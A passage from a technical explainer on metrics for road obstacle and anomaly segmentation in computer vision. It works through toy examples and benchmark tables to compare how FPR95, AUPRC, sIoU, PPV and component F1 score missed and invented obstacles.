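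Some detectors have a much lower FPR95 on these images. SAFe, the detector by Delić and colleagues, has an FPR95 of 16.9 percent under the same conditions, while EAM, another Mask2Former detector, has 95.4 percent. EAM has a much better AUPRC, at 54.5 percent against SAFe's 32.1 percent. SAFe therefore ranks the hardest anomalies higher than EAM does, but has more false positives near the top of its ranking.

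The results also depend heavily on the camera. In Delić and colleagues' figures for obstacles on the road, UNO and RbA, trained on ISSU's own images, have FPR95 values of 1.2 and 1.7 percent on the still images. On video frames from a different camera, these rise to 92.3 percent for UNO and 33.7 percent for RbA, although their AUPRC values are almost equal, at 56.1 and 57.2 percent. FPR95 shows a large difference in how the two detectors rank the hardest obstacles that AUPRC alone would hide, but it doesn't show whether that difference comes from one large object or dozens of small ones.

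### When 95 percent recall is out of reach

Some detectors cannot reach 95 percent recall at any useful threshold. *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues, 2024) uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM) to divide the image into segments, then classifies each as obstacle or free road. Anything that SAM does not outline as a separate segment counts as free road by default.

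On LostAndFound, SAM's outlines missed more than 5 percent of the obstacles, so Shoeb and colleagues left FPR95 blank. They attribute the misses to small objects that fall between the regularly spaced points that prompt SAM. If the missed pixels all share the lowest score with the road, reaching 95 percent recall requires marking every pixel as an obstacle, and FPR95 is 100 percent. Leaving the entry blank removes that warning from the results table, while the same detector has the best component F1 in the comparison. On RoadObstacle21, its FPR95 is 0.2 percent.

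### FPR90 and recall at a fixed false positive rate

Requiring less recall reduces the influence of the hardest pixels. *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (Reichard, Brasch and colleagues, 2025) reports FPR90, the false positive rate at 90 percent recall, alongside FPR95 to account for the dependence on the threshold. The paper compares its detector Clipomaly, which also names anomalies, with the older Maskomaly on RoadAnomaly.

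| Detector | FPR90 | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Clipomaly | 6.8% | 14.9% |
| Maskomaly | 12.0% | 12.9% |

Clipomaly has the lower false positive rate at 90 percent recall, and Maskomaly has the lower rate at 95 percent. (Another table in the paper gives Maskomaly an FPR95 of 11.9 percent, slightly below its FPR90, which is impossible because the false positive rate cannot fall as recall rises.) The two values are more informative together because they show that Clipomaly's false positive rate more than doubles between 90 and 95 percent recall, while Maskomaly's hardly changes. The anomaly pixels that Clipomaly detects only in that range therefore score much lower than those it has already detected at 90 percent.

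FPR90 jumps like FPR95, but at 10 percent missed anomalous area, twice as much as FPR95 allows. It would not help much with RbA and UNO on ISSU, where their ROC curves flatten near 80 percent recall.

Laskar and colleagues also report the reverse measurement, recall at a 5 percent false positive rate. If a detector loses an obstacle that makes up 6 percent of the anomalous area, this recall falls by at most six percentage points, whereas FPR95 can rise from near 0 to near 100. It also describes a part of the curve closer to where a detector might operate. But it is still a share of pixels, so missing a small obstacle barely changes it.

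The false positive limit needs to suit the dataset. In a fully evaluated 2048 × 1024 image, 5 percent of the pixels is about 105,000, the area of a square 324 pixels wide. On RoadObstacle21, a detector with 80 percent recall at a 5 percent false positive rate would have a precision of about 5 percent. With a limit of 0.1 percent, its precision at the same recall would be 71 percent.

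## How do sIoU, PPV and component F1 score obstacles?

Chan and colleagues brought component metrics into road anomaly segmentation with the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark. Their procedure starts from the mask at one pixel threshold δ and has six steps:

1. Group the anomalous pixels of the annotation into true components, and the marked pixels of the mask into predicted components.
2. For each true component, compute sIoU, which measures how closely the predictions that touch it match its area.
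3. For each predicted component, compute PPV, the share of its pixels that lie on true anomalies.
4. Choose an overlap threshold τ. A true component counts as found if its sIoU is above τ and as missed otherwise. A predicted component counts as false if its PPV is τ or lower.
5. Add up the found, missed and false components over all test images and compute F1 from the three totals.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for τ = 0.25, 0.30 and so on up to 0.75, then average the eleven F1 values.

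### The formulas

Let T be a true component, U all predicted components that share at least one pixel with T, and A the pixels of every other true component. Then

sIoU(T) = |T ∩ U| / |(T ∪ U) ∖ A|

The vertical bars mean "number of pixels in". The numerator counts the pixels of T that the mask covers. The denominator counts all pixels that belong to T or to a prediction touching it, minus any that lie on other true components. Without the subtraction of A, this would be the ordinary intersection over union (IoU).

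For a predicted component D, let V be all true components that share at least one pixel with D. Then

PPV(D) = |D ∩ V| / |D|

With TP, FN and FP now standing for the numbers of found, missed and false components at a given τ,

F1(τ) = 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP)

mean component F1 = (F1(0.25) + F1(0.30) + … + F1(0.75)) / 11

In the toy image from the start, one predicted patch covers 36 of the tyre's 40 pixels and 9 pixels of asphalt. The tyre's sIoU is 36/49, or 0.73, and the patch's PPV is 36/45, or 0.80. The box has an sIoU of 0 because no prediction touches it, and the patch on the manhole cover has a PPV of 0. With τ at 0.5, the detector finds one obstacle, misses one and predicts one false component, so F1 is 2/4, or 50 percent. F1 stays at 50 percent up to τ = 0.70. At 0.75 the tyre also counts as missed and F1 drops to 0, so the mean component F1 is 45 percent.

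Some papers print the formulas incorrectly. *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* has an intersection in the denominator of sIoU where the union should be. The numerator and denominator would then be equal, so any obstacle that shares even one pixel with a prediction would have an sIoU of 1. The paper's PPV formula compares a prediction with other predictions instead of with the annotation. These are presumably misprints, because the benchmark computes the test scores itself from private labels, but code based on the printed formulas would report scores that are far too high.

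### Two obstacles under one prediction

Suppose two obstacles of 400 pixels each lie 200 pixels of road apart, and a single predicted component of 1,000 pixels covers both obstacles and the gap. For either obstacle,

IoU = 400 / 1,000 = 0.40

sIoU = 400 / (1,000 − 400) = 0.67

and the prediction has

PPV = 800 / 1,000 = 0.80

Ordinary IoU counts the neighbouring obstacle as if it were road wrongly marked as obstacle. sIoU removes the neighbour's 400 pixels from the denominator but keeps the 200 pixels of gap, which are an error. Both obstacles therefore count as found for every τ up to 0.65, and the prediction never counts as false. The mean component F1 is 9/11, or 82 percent. With ordinary IoU, both obstacles would count as found only at τ = 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, and the mean would be 27 percent.

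The difference grows with the number of obstacles. If one predicted mask completely covers five sheep of equal size, the ordinary IoU of each sheep is at most 0.20, so all five would count as missed even at the most lenient τ.

An illustration on the SegmentMeIfYouCan website shows the effect on a real mask, in which one prediction covers two neighbouring anomalies of different sizes.

| | Ordinary IoU | sIoU |
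|---|---|---|
| Larger anomaly | 68.18% | 87.01% |
| Smaller anomaly | 21.68% | 68.44% |

The smaller anomaly gains more because its neighbour accounts for most of the prediction. These percentages imply that the prediction covers about three times as many pixels of the larger anomaly as of the smaller one, and that only about a tenth of the combined area is either prediction that spills outside the anomalies or anomaly that the prediction misses. The smaller anomaly would count as missed at all eleven thresholds under ordinary IoU, but it counts as found at nine under sIoU.

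A prediction that merges two true components still gives each an sIoU below 1. The components have at least one pixel of something else between them, or they would be a single component, and the prediction has to include part of that gap to join them. Chan and colleagues give an example with a very narrow gap, where ordinary IoU is 0.50 and sIoU is 0.99.

### One obstacle in five fragments

The opposite case is an obstacle that the mask breaks into pieces. Suppose five separate fragments of 160 pixels each lie entirely on an obstacle of 1,000 pixels. All five touch it, so U contains all of them:

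sIoU = (5 × 160) / 1,000 = 0.80

Each fragment has a PPV of 160/160, or 1.0. At every τ up to 0.75, the obstacle counts as found and there are no false components, so the mean component F1 is 100 percent.

A metric that matched each prediction to at most one object would instead give an F1 of 0. Each fragment has an IoU of only 0.16 with the obstacle, below the lowest τ, so the obstacle would count as missed and all five fragments as false positives.

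The adjustment A has no effect here because there is only one true component. Combining all the predictions that touch an obstacle handles obstacles predicted in fragments, and subtracting A handles predictions that merge several obstacles.

### Why the counts come from two different lists

The benchmark counts found and missed obstacles among the true components, and false detections among the predicted components. It needs both because an obstacle left out of the predicted mask has no predicted component to count, and a hallucinated obstacle has no true one.

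Found and missed components therefore always add up to the number of true components, which is 388 for RoadObstacle21. The sum of found and false components can differ from the number of predictions, because one prediction produces two found obstacles in the merged example and five predictions produce one in the fragment example. So TP / (TP + FP) has the same form as ordinary precision but doesn't measure the share of predictions that are correct.

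The two lists also use different measures with the same τ. When one prediction touches one obstacle, sIoU and PPV have the same numerator, but the denominator of sIoU also includes the part of the obstacle that the prediction leaves uncovered. sIoU can then never exceed PPV. As a result, a prediction that is too small costs less than one that is too large:

| Prediction for a 1,000-pixel obstacle | sIoU | PPV | Result at τ = 0.5 |
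|---|---|---|---|
| 400 pixels, all on the obstacle | 0.40 | 1.00 | one missed, none false |
| 2,500 pixels, covering the whole obstacle | 0.40 | 0.40 | one missed, one false |

The 400-pixel prediction lies on the obstacle, so it is not a hallucination, but it does not count as finding it. The 2,500-pixel prediction covers the whole obstacle but counts as two errors.

An obstacle can also count as found while a prediction touching it counts as false. Suppose one predicted patch covers 900 pixels of a 1,000-pixel obstacle, and another covers 50 more along with 200 pixels of road. The obstacle's sIoU is 950/1,200, or 0.79, but the second patch's PPV is 50/250, or 0.20.

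### What τ changes

When τ is higher, an obstacle needs a more accurate outline to count as found. The table shows how this affects three detectors on RoadObstacle21, using the counts of missed obstacles and false detections that Chan and colleagues publish. SynBoost extends image resynthesis with measures of the segmentation network's uncertainty.

| Detector | τ | Found | Missed | False | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
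| Maximized entropy | 0.25 | 252 | 136 | 151 | 63.7% |
| | 0.50 | 211 | 177 | 158 | 55.7% |
| | 0.75 | 141 | 247 | 174 | 40.1% |
| SynBoost | 0.25 | 255 | 133 | 352 | 51.3% |
| | 0.50 | 203 | 185 | 363 | 42.6% |
| | 0.75 | 102 | 286 | 414 | 22.6% |
| Road inpainting | 0.25 | 309 | 79 | 580 | 48.4% |
| | 0.50 | 257 | 131 | 586 | 41.8% |
| | 0.75 | 148 | 240 | 611 | 25.8% |

The missed count depends on τ much more than the false count does, so a missed count means little unless τ is known. Raising τ from 0.25 to 0.75 increases maximized entropy's missed obstacles from 136 to 247, but its false components only from 151 to 174. Most of these false components are at least three quarters road, so they would be false at any reasonable τ. But 111 of the 247 obstacles missed at 0.75 have an sIoU between 0.25 and 0.75, so the mask marks part of them.

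The choice of τ can also change which detector looks better. SynBoost has the higher F1 at 0.25 and 0.50, but road inpainting does at 0.75. Their averages over all eleven thresholds are almost equal, at 40.4 and 40.2 percent. In their 2025 survey, Shoeb and colleagues give this sensitivity as the reason for averaging. Averaging removes the need to choose a single τ, but the result still depends on the pixel threshold δ and any clean-up of the mask.

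The near tie hides very different behaviour. At τ = 0.5, road inpainting misses 54 fewer obstacles than SynBoost but produces 223 more false components. How F1 trades one kind of error against the other becomes clear if N is the number of true components. Since TP + FN = N,

F1 = 2TP / (N + TP + FP)

The number of ground-truth obstacles is fixed, so a detector that finds one more can add 2/F1 − 1 false components without lowering its F1. That is 1.5 false components at an F1 of 80 percent, 4 at 40 percent and 19 at 10 percent. The trade-off between misses and false alarms therefore depends on the detector's current F1 rather than on road safety, and weak detectors can add more false alarms per additional obstacle than strong ones.

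Pixel F1 uses the same formula, but with pixel counts of true positives, false negatives and false positives. By default, the benchmark creates each detector's mask using the threshold δ that gives the best pixel F1, then removes very small patches before counting components. Pixel F1 and component F1 are therefore computed on nearly the same mask.

| Detector | Test set | Best pixel F1 | Mean component F1 |
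|---|---|---|---|
| Maximized entropy | RoadObstacle21 | 79.6% | 54.2% |
| Maximized entropy | RoadAnomaly21 | 77.4% | 34.5% |
| Image resynthesis | RoadAnomaly21 | 60.5% | 12.9% |

The drop is largest for image resynthesis, whose mask has 1,187 false components at τ = 0.25 on a test set with 262 true ones. The false components' total area can't be very large, or pixel F1 would be much lower.

### Mean sIoU, mean PPV and mean component F1

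Results tables usually list three component scores side by side, and each is an average over something different:

- Mean sIoU averages over true components, including those with an sIoU of 0.
- Mean PPV averages over predicted components.
- Mean component F1 averages over the eleven values of τ.

Mean component F1 uses counts derived from both sIoU and PPV, so it is only loosely true that it is a balanced measure combining the two, as Shoeb and colleagues describe it in their work on segment-level detection. It is not an average of the other two columns, as the RoadObstacle21 figures from their 2025 survey show. LR is the segment-level detector.

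| Detector | Mean sIoU | Mean PPV | Mean component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 71.0% | 72.2% | 77.7% |
| LR | 62.9% | 81.9% | 78.4% |
| JSR-Net | 18.6% | 24.5% | 11.0% |
| Embedding density | 35.6% | 2.9% | 2.3% |

F1 is higher than both mean sIoU and mean PPV for UNO, but lower than both for JSR-Net and embedding density. This happens because F1 depends only on whether each component's sIoU or PPV exceeds τ, not on by how much. If a detector covers 80 percent of every obstacle and marks no road, its mean sIoU is 80 percent but its mean component F1 is 100 percent, because 0.80 is above every τ. If it covers only 20 percent, which is below every τ, its mean sIoU is 20 percent and its F1 is 0.

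Neither mean sIoU nor mean PPV is informative alone. On RoadObstacle21, embedding density has about twice the mean sIoU of image resynthesis. At τ = 0.25 it misses 145 obstacles, only nine more than maximized entropy, but it also produces 10,972 false components, compared with 151 for maximized entropy. These barely affect mean sIoU, because a false component that touches no obstacle isn't included in any obstacle's sIoU.

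Mean PPV has the reverse problem. On LostAndFound test-NoKnown, maximum softmax, the simplest class-probability method, has a mean PPV of 62.2 percent, almost the same as maximized entropy's 63.1 percent. But at τ = 0.5, maximum softmax misses 1,575 of the 1,709 obstacles, twice as many as maximized entropy.

Fragments also inflate mean PPV. If a mask contains the five correct fragments from the earlier example and one false component, its mean PPV is 5/6, or 83 percent. If the same 800 correct pixels form a single component, mean PPV falls to 50 percent. F1 is 67 percent in both cases because each mask has one found obstacle and one false component.

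Mean component F1 is not always comparable between publications. For the maximized entropy detector on RoadObstacle21, Chan and colleagues list 54.2 percent, while the 2025 survey lists 48.5 percent. Both give a mean sIoU of 47.9 percent and a mean PPV of 62.6 percent, so they probably scored identical masks but computed or averaged F1 differently. On LostAndFound test-NoKnown, the same detector has 55.0 percent in one source and 49.9 percent in the other. A gap of about five points between detectors therefore means little if their F1 scores come from different publications.

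### From predicted segments to true obstacles

sIoU began as a tool for a different task. Rottmann, Colling and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation*, wanted to tell which segments in an ordinary segmentation network's output were wrong, using only the network's class probabilities and no annotation. The problem was common. On the 500 Cityscapes validation images, a quarter of the 45,194 segments from the stronger of two networks did not overlap any true segment of the same class. For the weaker network, the share was 42 percent.

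They also wanted to predict how well each segment matched the annotation, and ordinary IoU gave misleading targets. In one of their examples, a traffic light cuts a predicted area of vegetation in two. The small piece beside the light is correct, but its IoU is very low because the true area of vegetation is so much larger. Their adjusted IoU leaves out the parts of the true segment that other predictions already cover:

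adjusted IoU(D) = |D ∩ V| / |D ∪ (V ∖ Q)|

D is a predicted segment, V the true segments of the same class that it touches, and Q all predicted segments that touch V. For one of the five 160-pixel fragments, the denominator leaves out the other four and includes only the fragment itself and the 200 uncovered pixels of the obstacle, so the value is 160/360, or 0.44, instead of 0.16. The adjusted values were also slightly easier to predict, as a linear model explained about two percentage points more of their variation than it did for ordinary IoU.

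Chan and colleagues swapped the roles of annotation and prediction. Their sIoU has the same form, but it gives one value to each true component and leaves out the parts of the predictions that correctly cover other true components. This suits a benchmark because a completely missed obstacle scores 0. In the original version, it would have no score, since no predicted segment touches it.

Rottmann and colleagues also considered dividing the overlap by the size of the predicted segment, which is how the benchmark defines PPV. They warned against using this ratio alone to measure performance, because it can equal 1 when the prediction covers just a small part of the true segment. The benchmark avoids this problem by using PPV only to identify false components and using sIoU to determine whether an obstacle counts as found.

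### Why regions and not separate objects

Chan and colleagues rejected object detection metrics because they care about covering anomalous regions, not about separating objects. Object detection metrics penalise a prediction that covers several objects, even if it marks exactly the area the car has to avoid.

Another reason to use sIoU instead of IoU is that obstacles that touch in the annotation form a single component. Suppose two crates of 400 pixels each touch in the image. They form one true component of 800 pixels, and a prediction that covers both exactly has an IoU of 1. If 10 pixels of road separate the crates, they become two components. A prediction that covers both crates and the gap then has an IoU of 0.49 with each crate, so both would count as missed at τ = 0.5, although only 10 pixels of the mask are wrong. The sIoU is 0.98 for each crate, so both count as found.

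Scoring regions works when a car only has to brake or steer around the whole area. For tracking, *OoDIS* scores individual objects with instance AP.

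## What happens to each score when a whole obstacle is missed or invented?

When a detector misses an obstacle, its pixel-level scores fall roughly in proportion to the obstacle's area, while component F1 falls by the same amount regardless of the obstacle's size. An invented obstacle hardly changes AUROC, and its effect on AUPRC depends on how high the detector scores its pixels. A small constructed test set lets us compute these effects exactly.

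### Three detectors, five obstacles

The test set has 1,000,000 pixels of normal road and five obstacles. A mattress covers 9,600 pixels and four bricks cover 100 pixels each, so 10,000 pixels are anomalous and the prevalence is about 1 percent. Three detectors produce these masks:

- Detector 1 marks the whole mattress and nothing else, so it misses all four bricks.
- Detector 2 marks 80 percent of every obstacle and no road.
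- Detector 3 marks the same obstacle pixels as Detector 2, plus twenty patches of empty road of 60 pixels each.

Marked pixels score higher than unmarked ones, and obstacle pixels outside the mask score like random road pixels. In Detector 3, the scores of the twenty hallucinated patches are mixed evenly with those of the marked obstacle pixels. Each patch is 60 pixels, just large enough to be kept in the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, where Chan and colleagues discard predicted components smaller than 50 pixels.

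| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles found | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Obstacles missed | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| False components | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| AUROC | 98.0% | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| AUPRC | 96.2% | 80.8% | 70.4% |
| FPR95 | 0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Mean component F1 | 33.3% | 100% | 33.3% |

All three pixel-level metrics rank Detector 1 first, although it misses four out of five obstacles. Component F1 ranks Detector 2 first and the other two equally.

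AUROC is the average fraction of normal pixels that an obstacle pixel outranks. In Detectors 1 and 2, a marked obstacle pixel outranks every normal pixel, and an unmarked one outranks half of them on average. Detector 1 therefore has an AUROC of 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.98, and Detector 2 has 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.90.

For AUPRC, precision is 100 percent at every marked pixel of the first two detectors. Below those, any mask that takes in a fraction *u* of the unmarked obstacle pixels also takes in a fraction *u* of the road. For Detector 1,

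precision = (9,600 + 400*u*) / (9,600 + 400*u* + 1,000,000*u*)

Precision averages 4.5 percent as *u* goes from 0 to 1, so the bricks add almost nothing to AUPRC, which is 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.045 = 0.962. The same calculation for Detector 2 gives 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.041 = 0.808.

FPR95 is measured at the threshold where 9,500 of the 10,000 anomalous pixels are marked. Detector 1 reaches that number within the mattress alone, before it marks any road. Detector 2 has marked only 8,000 anomalous pixels, and lowering its threshold enough to mark 1,500 of the remaining 2,000 also marks 75 percent of the road.

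At the component level, Detector 1 finds one obstacle and misses four, so its F1 is 2 / (2 + 4), or about 0.33. Detector 2 has an sIoU of 0.80 for every obstacle, which is above all eleven overlap thresholds, so all five obstacles count as hits. Detector 3 has the same five hits but adds twenty false components, so its F1 is 10 / (10 + 20), also about 0.33.

The 80 percent coverage favours Detector 2 because it is just above the highest τ, but the contrast does not depend on it. If Detector 2 covered only half of each obstacle, its AUPRC would fall to 52 percent, but its mean component F1 would be 45 percent, still higher than Detector 1's.

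### The cost of one missed obstacle

Suppose a detector misses one obstacle, whose pixels score like road, and ranks all other pixels perfectly. If that obstacle makes up a share *a* of the anomalous area, AUPRC falls by slightly less than *a* and AUROC falls by *a*/2. Component F1 falls by 1 / (2N − 1), where N is the number of obstacles, whatever the missed obstacle's size. FPR95 stays at 0 until *a* exceeds 5 percent, then jumps.

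| | Misses one brick | Misses the mattress |
|---|---|---|
| Share of anomalous area missed | 1% | 96% |
| AUROC | 99.5% | 52.0% |
| AUPRC | 99.0% | 5.2% |
| FPR95 | 0% | 94.8% |
| Mean component F1 | 88.9% | 88.9% |

A detector that misses the mattress scores very poorly on pixel-level metrics, while one that misses a brick scores almost perfectly. Both have the same component F1.

Real test sets have a wider range of anomaly sizes than this one. In RoadAnomaly21, the largest anomaly makes up between 3 and 7 percent of all anomalous pixels, depending on how many images have the larger of the two resolutions. Missing it would lower an otherwise perfect detector's AUPRC by roughly 3 to 7 points, while missing the smallest would lower it by at most about 0.001 points.

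*Lost and Found* (2016) called this bias the main drawback of the pixel-level ROC curve, and *Open-World Panoptic Segmentation* (2024) criticises AUPRC and FPR95 for the same reason.

Distance makes the problem worse because an obstacle twice as far away covers about a quarter as many pixels. A detector that recognises obstacles only at close range therefore loses little in a pooled pixel score. *Perspective Aware Road Obstacle Detection* (2022) argues that counting obstacles regardless of their distance and image size serves driving safety better. The argument is strong for a fast car, which has to start braking while the obstacle is still small in the image. It is weaker for nearby obstacles, because one that fills the view may be the one the car is about to hit, and component F1 gives it no extra weight.

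In the video benchmark *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*, Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on SOS, a set of German road sequences. Their results show how far pixel-level and object-level metrics can diverge. Max logit, in the table below, scores each pixel by the network's highest class output before conversion to a probability.

| Detector on SOS | AUPRC | FPR95 | Mean sIoU | Mean PPV | Component F1 |
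|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 86.2% | 7.7% | 8.2% | 9.3% | 7.5% |
| Max logit | 74.4% | 21.0% | 53.4% | 24.1% | 31.4% |

RbA has the highest AUPRC of all the detectors on SOS, yet its masks cover the average obstacle very poorly. The gap is surprisingly large given that Rai and colleagues, who describe pixel-level metrics as biased toward obstacle size, had already removed obstacles smaller than 225 pixels from this dataset. An AUPRC of 86.2 percent guarantees that some threshold δ captures at least 70 percent of the obstacle pixels with a precision of at least 54 percent. Either a few large obstacles account for most of those pixels, or the component scores were computed from a mask with a much worse δ. In the second case, RbA's low F1 would reflect the choice of threshold more than the detector's ability to find obstacles.

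### The cost of invented obstacles

Detector 3's twenty hallucinations cover 1,200 pixels, or 0.12 percent of the road. They can lower AUROC by at most 0.12 percentage points, because AUROC gives every normal pixel equal weight, and they actually lower it by 0.06 points. On a test set with a million normal pixels, no plausible number of small hallucinations would noticeably lower AUROC.

AUPRC fell by more than ten points only because the hallucinations scored as high as the real obstacles. A false pixel lowers precision only at obstacle pixels with lower scores. The next table shows the results for the same twenty patches with their scores raised or lowered.

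| Where the twenty hallucinations score | AUROC | AUPRC | Component F1 if the mask includes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above all obstacle pixels | 89.9% | 56.3% | 33.3% |
| Level with the marked obstacle pixels | 89.9% | 70.4% | 33.3% |
| Just below the marked obstacle pixels | 90.0% | 80.8% | 33.3% |

In the last row, AUPRC is only 0.02 points lower than with no hallucinations. Before the threshold δ reaches the false patches, the mask already contains 80 percent of the obstacle area at perfect precision, and the remaining 20 percent adds almost nothing to AUPRC with or without the hallucinations.

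The effect of these low-scoring patches on component F1 depends on the threshold δ. The benchmark's default δ, which gives the best pixel F1, would exclude them, and the mean component F1 would return to 100 percent. A slightly lower δ, which an operator might choose to try to catch fainter obstacles, would add all twenty to the mask at once. Neither AUPRC nor a component score computed at the default δ would show this risk.

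As in the toy image, pixel-level metrics do not depend on how the false pixels are arranged. Suppose the 1,200 false pixels keep the scores they have in Detector 3, level with the obstacles, but form different shapes:

| Arrangement of the 1,200 false pixels | AUPRC | False components | Mean component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty patches of 60 pixels | 70.4% | 20 | 33.3% |
| One patch of 1,200 pixels | 70.4% | 1 | 90.9% |
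| A rim around the five obstacles, in proportion to their size | 70.4% | 0 | 90.9% |

In the first row, the car could brake twenty times for obstacles that do not exist, and in the second, once. In the third, the only error is that real obstacles are detected as slightly too wide.

The equal F1 values in the last two rows are a coincidence. The single patch adds one false component at every τ, so F1 is always 10/11. The rim reduces every obstacle's sIoU to 0.71, so all five count as found at ten of the eleven thresholds and missed at τ = 0.75, which also averages to 10/11. Only the count of false components distinguishes an invented obstacle from a loose outline.

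### SynBoost and road inpainting

SynBoost and road inpainting, two detectors from the original SegmentMeIfYouCan results, show the same effects on real images. They nearly tie on mean component F1 on RoadObstacle21, and Chan and colleagues also tested both on LostAndFound test-NoKnown. Newer detectors score far better than either, but few published comparisons include full counts of missed and false components. The counts below are for τ = 0.25.

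| | SynBoost, RoadObstacle21 | Road inpainting, RoadObstacle21 | SynBoost, LostAndFound | Road inpainting, LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUPRC | 70.3% | 52.6% | 81.8% | 83.0% |
| FPR95 | 3.1% | 47.1% | 4.6% | 35.7% |
| Mean component F1 | 40.4% | 40.2% | 53.0% | 56.9% |
| Obstacles missed | 133 of 388 (34%) | 79 of 388 (20%) | 767 of 1,709 (45%) | 631 of 1,709 (37%) |
| False components | 352 | 580 | 203 | 635 |
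| False components per image | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

On RoadObstacle21, SynBoost scores clearly better on both pixel-level metrics, AUPRC and FPR95, even though it misses 54 more obstacles than the other detector. It might still be the right choice because it also produces 228 fewer false components, but someone comparing only the pixel-level scores would probably never know about this trade-off.

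On LostAndFound, road inpainting again misses fewer obstacles than SynBoost but invents more. Its AUPRC is slightly better this time, but its FPR95 is still much worse.

Component F1 hides the difference in another way. Dividing its formula by the number of found obstacles gives

F1 = 2 / (2 + E), where E = (missed + false) / found

F1 therefore depends only on the number of errors per found obstacle, and a miss counts the same as a false alarm. Detector 1 finds one obstacle and misses four, while Detector 3 finds five and raises twenty false alarms. Both make four errors per found obstacle, so both have an F1 of 33.3 percent. On RoadObstacle21 at τ = 0.25, SynBoost makes 1.9 errors per found obstacle and road inpainting makes 2.1, but their proportions of misses and false alarms are very different.

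This also explains why road inpainting overtakes SynBoost at τ = 0.75. For each additional obstacle it finds, road inpainting produces just over four more false components than SynBoost at both τ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75. Its F1 drops below SynBoost's if that number exceeds 2.9 at τ = 0.25, but the limit rises to 7.8 at τ = 0.75 because SynBoost's F1 is lower there.

The missed and false counts therefore need to be read separately. Road inpainting's extra detections may be well worth having if a second sensor can check each alarm before the car brakes, but they may not be if every false component causes hard braking on a motorway. *Lost and Found* already separated the two kinds of error by plotting how well predictions overlapped each obstacle against the number of false detections per frame.

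Results by road surface suggest where road inpainting's low AUPRC comes from. Chan and colleagues divided the 327 images of RoadObstacle21 into seven groups:

| Surface | Images | AUPRC, SynBoost | AUPRC, road inpainting | Mean F1, SynBoost | Mean F1, road inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked road with snow beside it | 40 | 46.1% | 21.0% | 14.7% | 18.4% |
| Wet road reflecting the sun | 72 | 43.1% | 29.4% | 25.4% | 22.0% |
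| Dark asphalt with leaves | 47 | 89.3% | 77.0% | 66.5% | 47.2% |
| Gravel | 33 | 84.7% | 88.4% | 54.5% | 74.7% |
| Grey asphalt | 66 | 81.2% | 93.5% | 54.0% | 79.8% |
| Motorway | 30 | 53.8% | 83.1% | 48.8% | 78.1% |
| Brick | 39 | 89.8% | 93.5% | 70.3% | 73.7% |

Road inpainting has the higher AUPRC on four of the seven surfaces, which account for just over half of the images, and the higher component F1 on five. But its pooled AUPRC is 18 points lower. Pooling ranks the pixels from all images together, so a high-scoring patch of wet road in one image can outrank a real obstacle on dry asphalt in another. The per-surface scores are probably somewhat too high for both detectors, since the benchmark's default procedure would have chosen a new δ for each surface.

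### Results by obstacle size

If pooled pixel scores mostly reflect large obstacles, breaking the results down by size should reveal failures that the pooled scores don't show. Chan and colleagues sorted the ground-truth components of each test set into eight size groups with nearly equal numbers of components. In RoadObstacle21, the group of smallest obstacles has 66 components and the other groups have 46 each. In RoadAnomaly21, the group of smallest obstacles has 35 and the others have 32 each.

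In each group, they measured mean sIoU, which rose with size, and the share of components that a detector missed completely. To find that share, they set τ to 0, so that a single correctly marked pixel counted as a detection. The earlier finding that detectors more often miss every pixel of small obstacles comes from this test.

One objection to component metrics is that many "missed" obstacles are partly marked, so a car might still react to them. The test with τ at 0 addresses this by counting an obstacle as missed only when none of its pixels are marked. The clean-up may complicate the results because it deletes patches under 50 pixels, and the smallest obstacle has 18, so even a perfect detection of it would be deleted. This seems to matter little overall, since without the clean-up, at τ = 0.5, road inpainting misses 127 obstacles instead of 131 and SynBoost still misses 185.

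The ISSU dataset of Indian road scenes allows a closer comparison between types of detector. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* divides anomalies into four classes by area:

- tiny, from 7 × 7 to 16 × 16 pixels
- small, up to 48 × 48 pixels
- large, up to 112 × 112 pixels
- very large, anything above that

The evaluation ignores anomalies smaller than 7 × 7 pixels. One anomaly at the lower limit of the very large class covers as much area as 49 anomalies at the upper limit of the tiny class.

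The table compares PixOOD, which scores each pixel using features from a pretrained network, with three detectors that score whole regions. All four were trained on ISSU images, and the region-based ones also used outlier data. AUPRC covers anomalies of every size, and the other columns give component F1 for each class on the still images.

| Detector | AUPRC | Tiny | Small | Large | Very large |
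|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | 20.3% | 22.4% | 43.6% | 51.2% | 20.3% |
| RbA | 79.1% | 11.9% | 32.7% | 71.4% | 69.9% |
| EAM | 76.8% | 17.2% | 39.7% | 73.7% | 68.2% |
| UNO | 71.4% | 28.5% | 51.1% | 77.8% | 68.3% |

RbA has the highest AUPRC but the lowest F1 on tiny and small anomalies. PixOOD's AUPRC is about a quarter of RbA's, yet its F1 on tiny anomalies is nearly twice as high. On very large anomalies the order reverses, and PixOOD falls far behind all three region-based detectors. According to the paper, this is because detectors struggle to segment very large objects accurately and completely, especially when they work pixel by pixel. A detector that classifies whole regions can mark the entire object in one decision.

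UNO, a region-based detector like RbA, has the best F1 on tiny, small and large anomalies, so region-based detectors are not inherently bad at tiny ones. Someone choosing between the two by AUPRC would pick RbA, which scores almost eight points higher, but its F1 on tiny anomalies is less than half of UNO's.

The supplement to *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* shows a similar pattern on the video frames. PixOOD has a higher F1 than RbA on tiny anomalies (14.6 percent versus 6.5 percent), but a lower one on very large anomalies (9.1 percent versus 39.8 percent). JSR-Net, which looks for poorly reconstructed pixels, has an AUPRC of only 2.3 percent on the video frames, but its F1 on tiny anomalies is 33.5 percent, close to UNO's 35.2 percent.

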